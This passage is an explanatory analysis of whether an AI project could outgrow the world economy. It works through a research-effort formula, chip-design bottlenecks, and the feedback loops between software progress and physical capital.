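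In most other fields, research also needs laboratories, instruments and materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for this by writing research effort as

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is physical labor and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes to wages. If a project had a thousand times as much thinking but the same laboratories, its research effort would rise about 126-fold.

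If b/c is a third, as it is for the whole economy, this would eventually make the project's technology about five times as advanced as it would otherwise be. Its growth would then return to the earlier rate unless research effort kept growing faster than before. If output rose in proportion to technology, a project that began with 1 percent of world output would reach about 5 percent, even if nobody else advanced faster. The calculation assumes that thinking can partly replace equipment. If it can't, the gain would be smaller.

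Chip design is an intermediate case. Its b/c is about 5 by Jones's figures, much higher than for AI software, so extra researchers would have an unusually large effect. But a better design doesn't add AI researchers until a factory has made the chips. An isolated project would therefore improve its software first and wait for its hardware, unless it had already built the factories.

To outgrow the world, a project would have to turn its software lead into more chips, power stations and robots, as in Davidson's scenario, where a company's physical capital doubles every month. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns money to buy more computing power and data. They expect it to be slower than the software loop. A project that trades can use this loop by buying from existing suppliers, but an isolated one also has to build its own suppliers.
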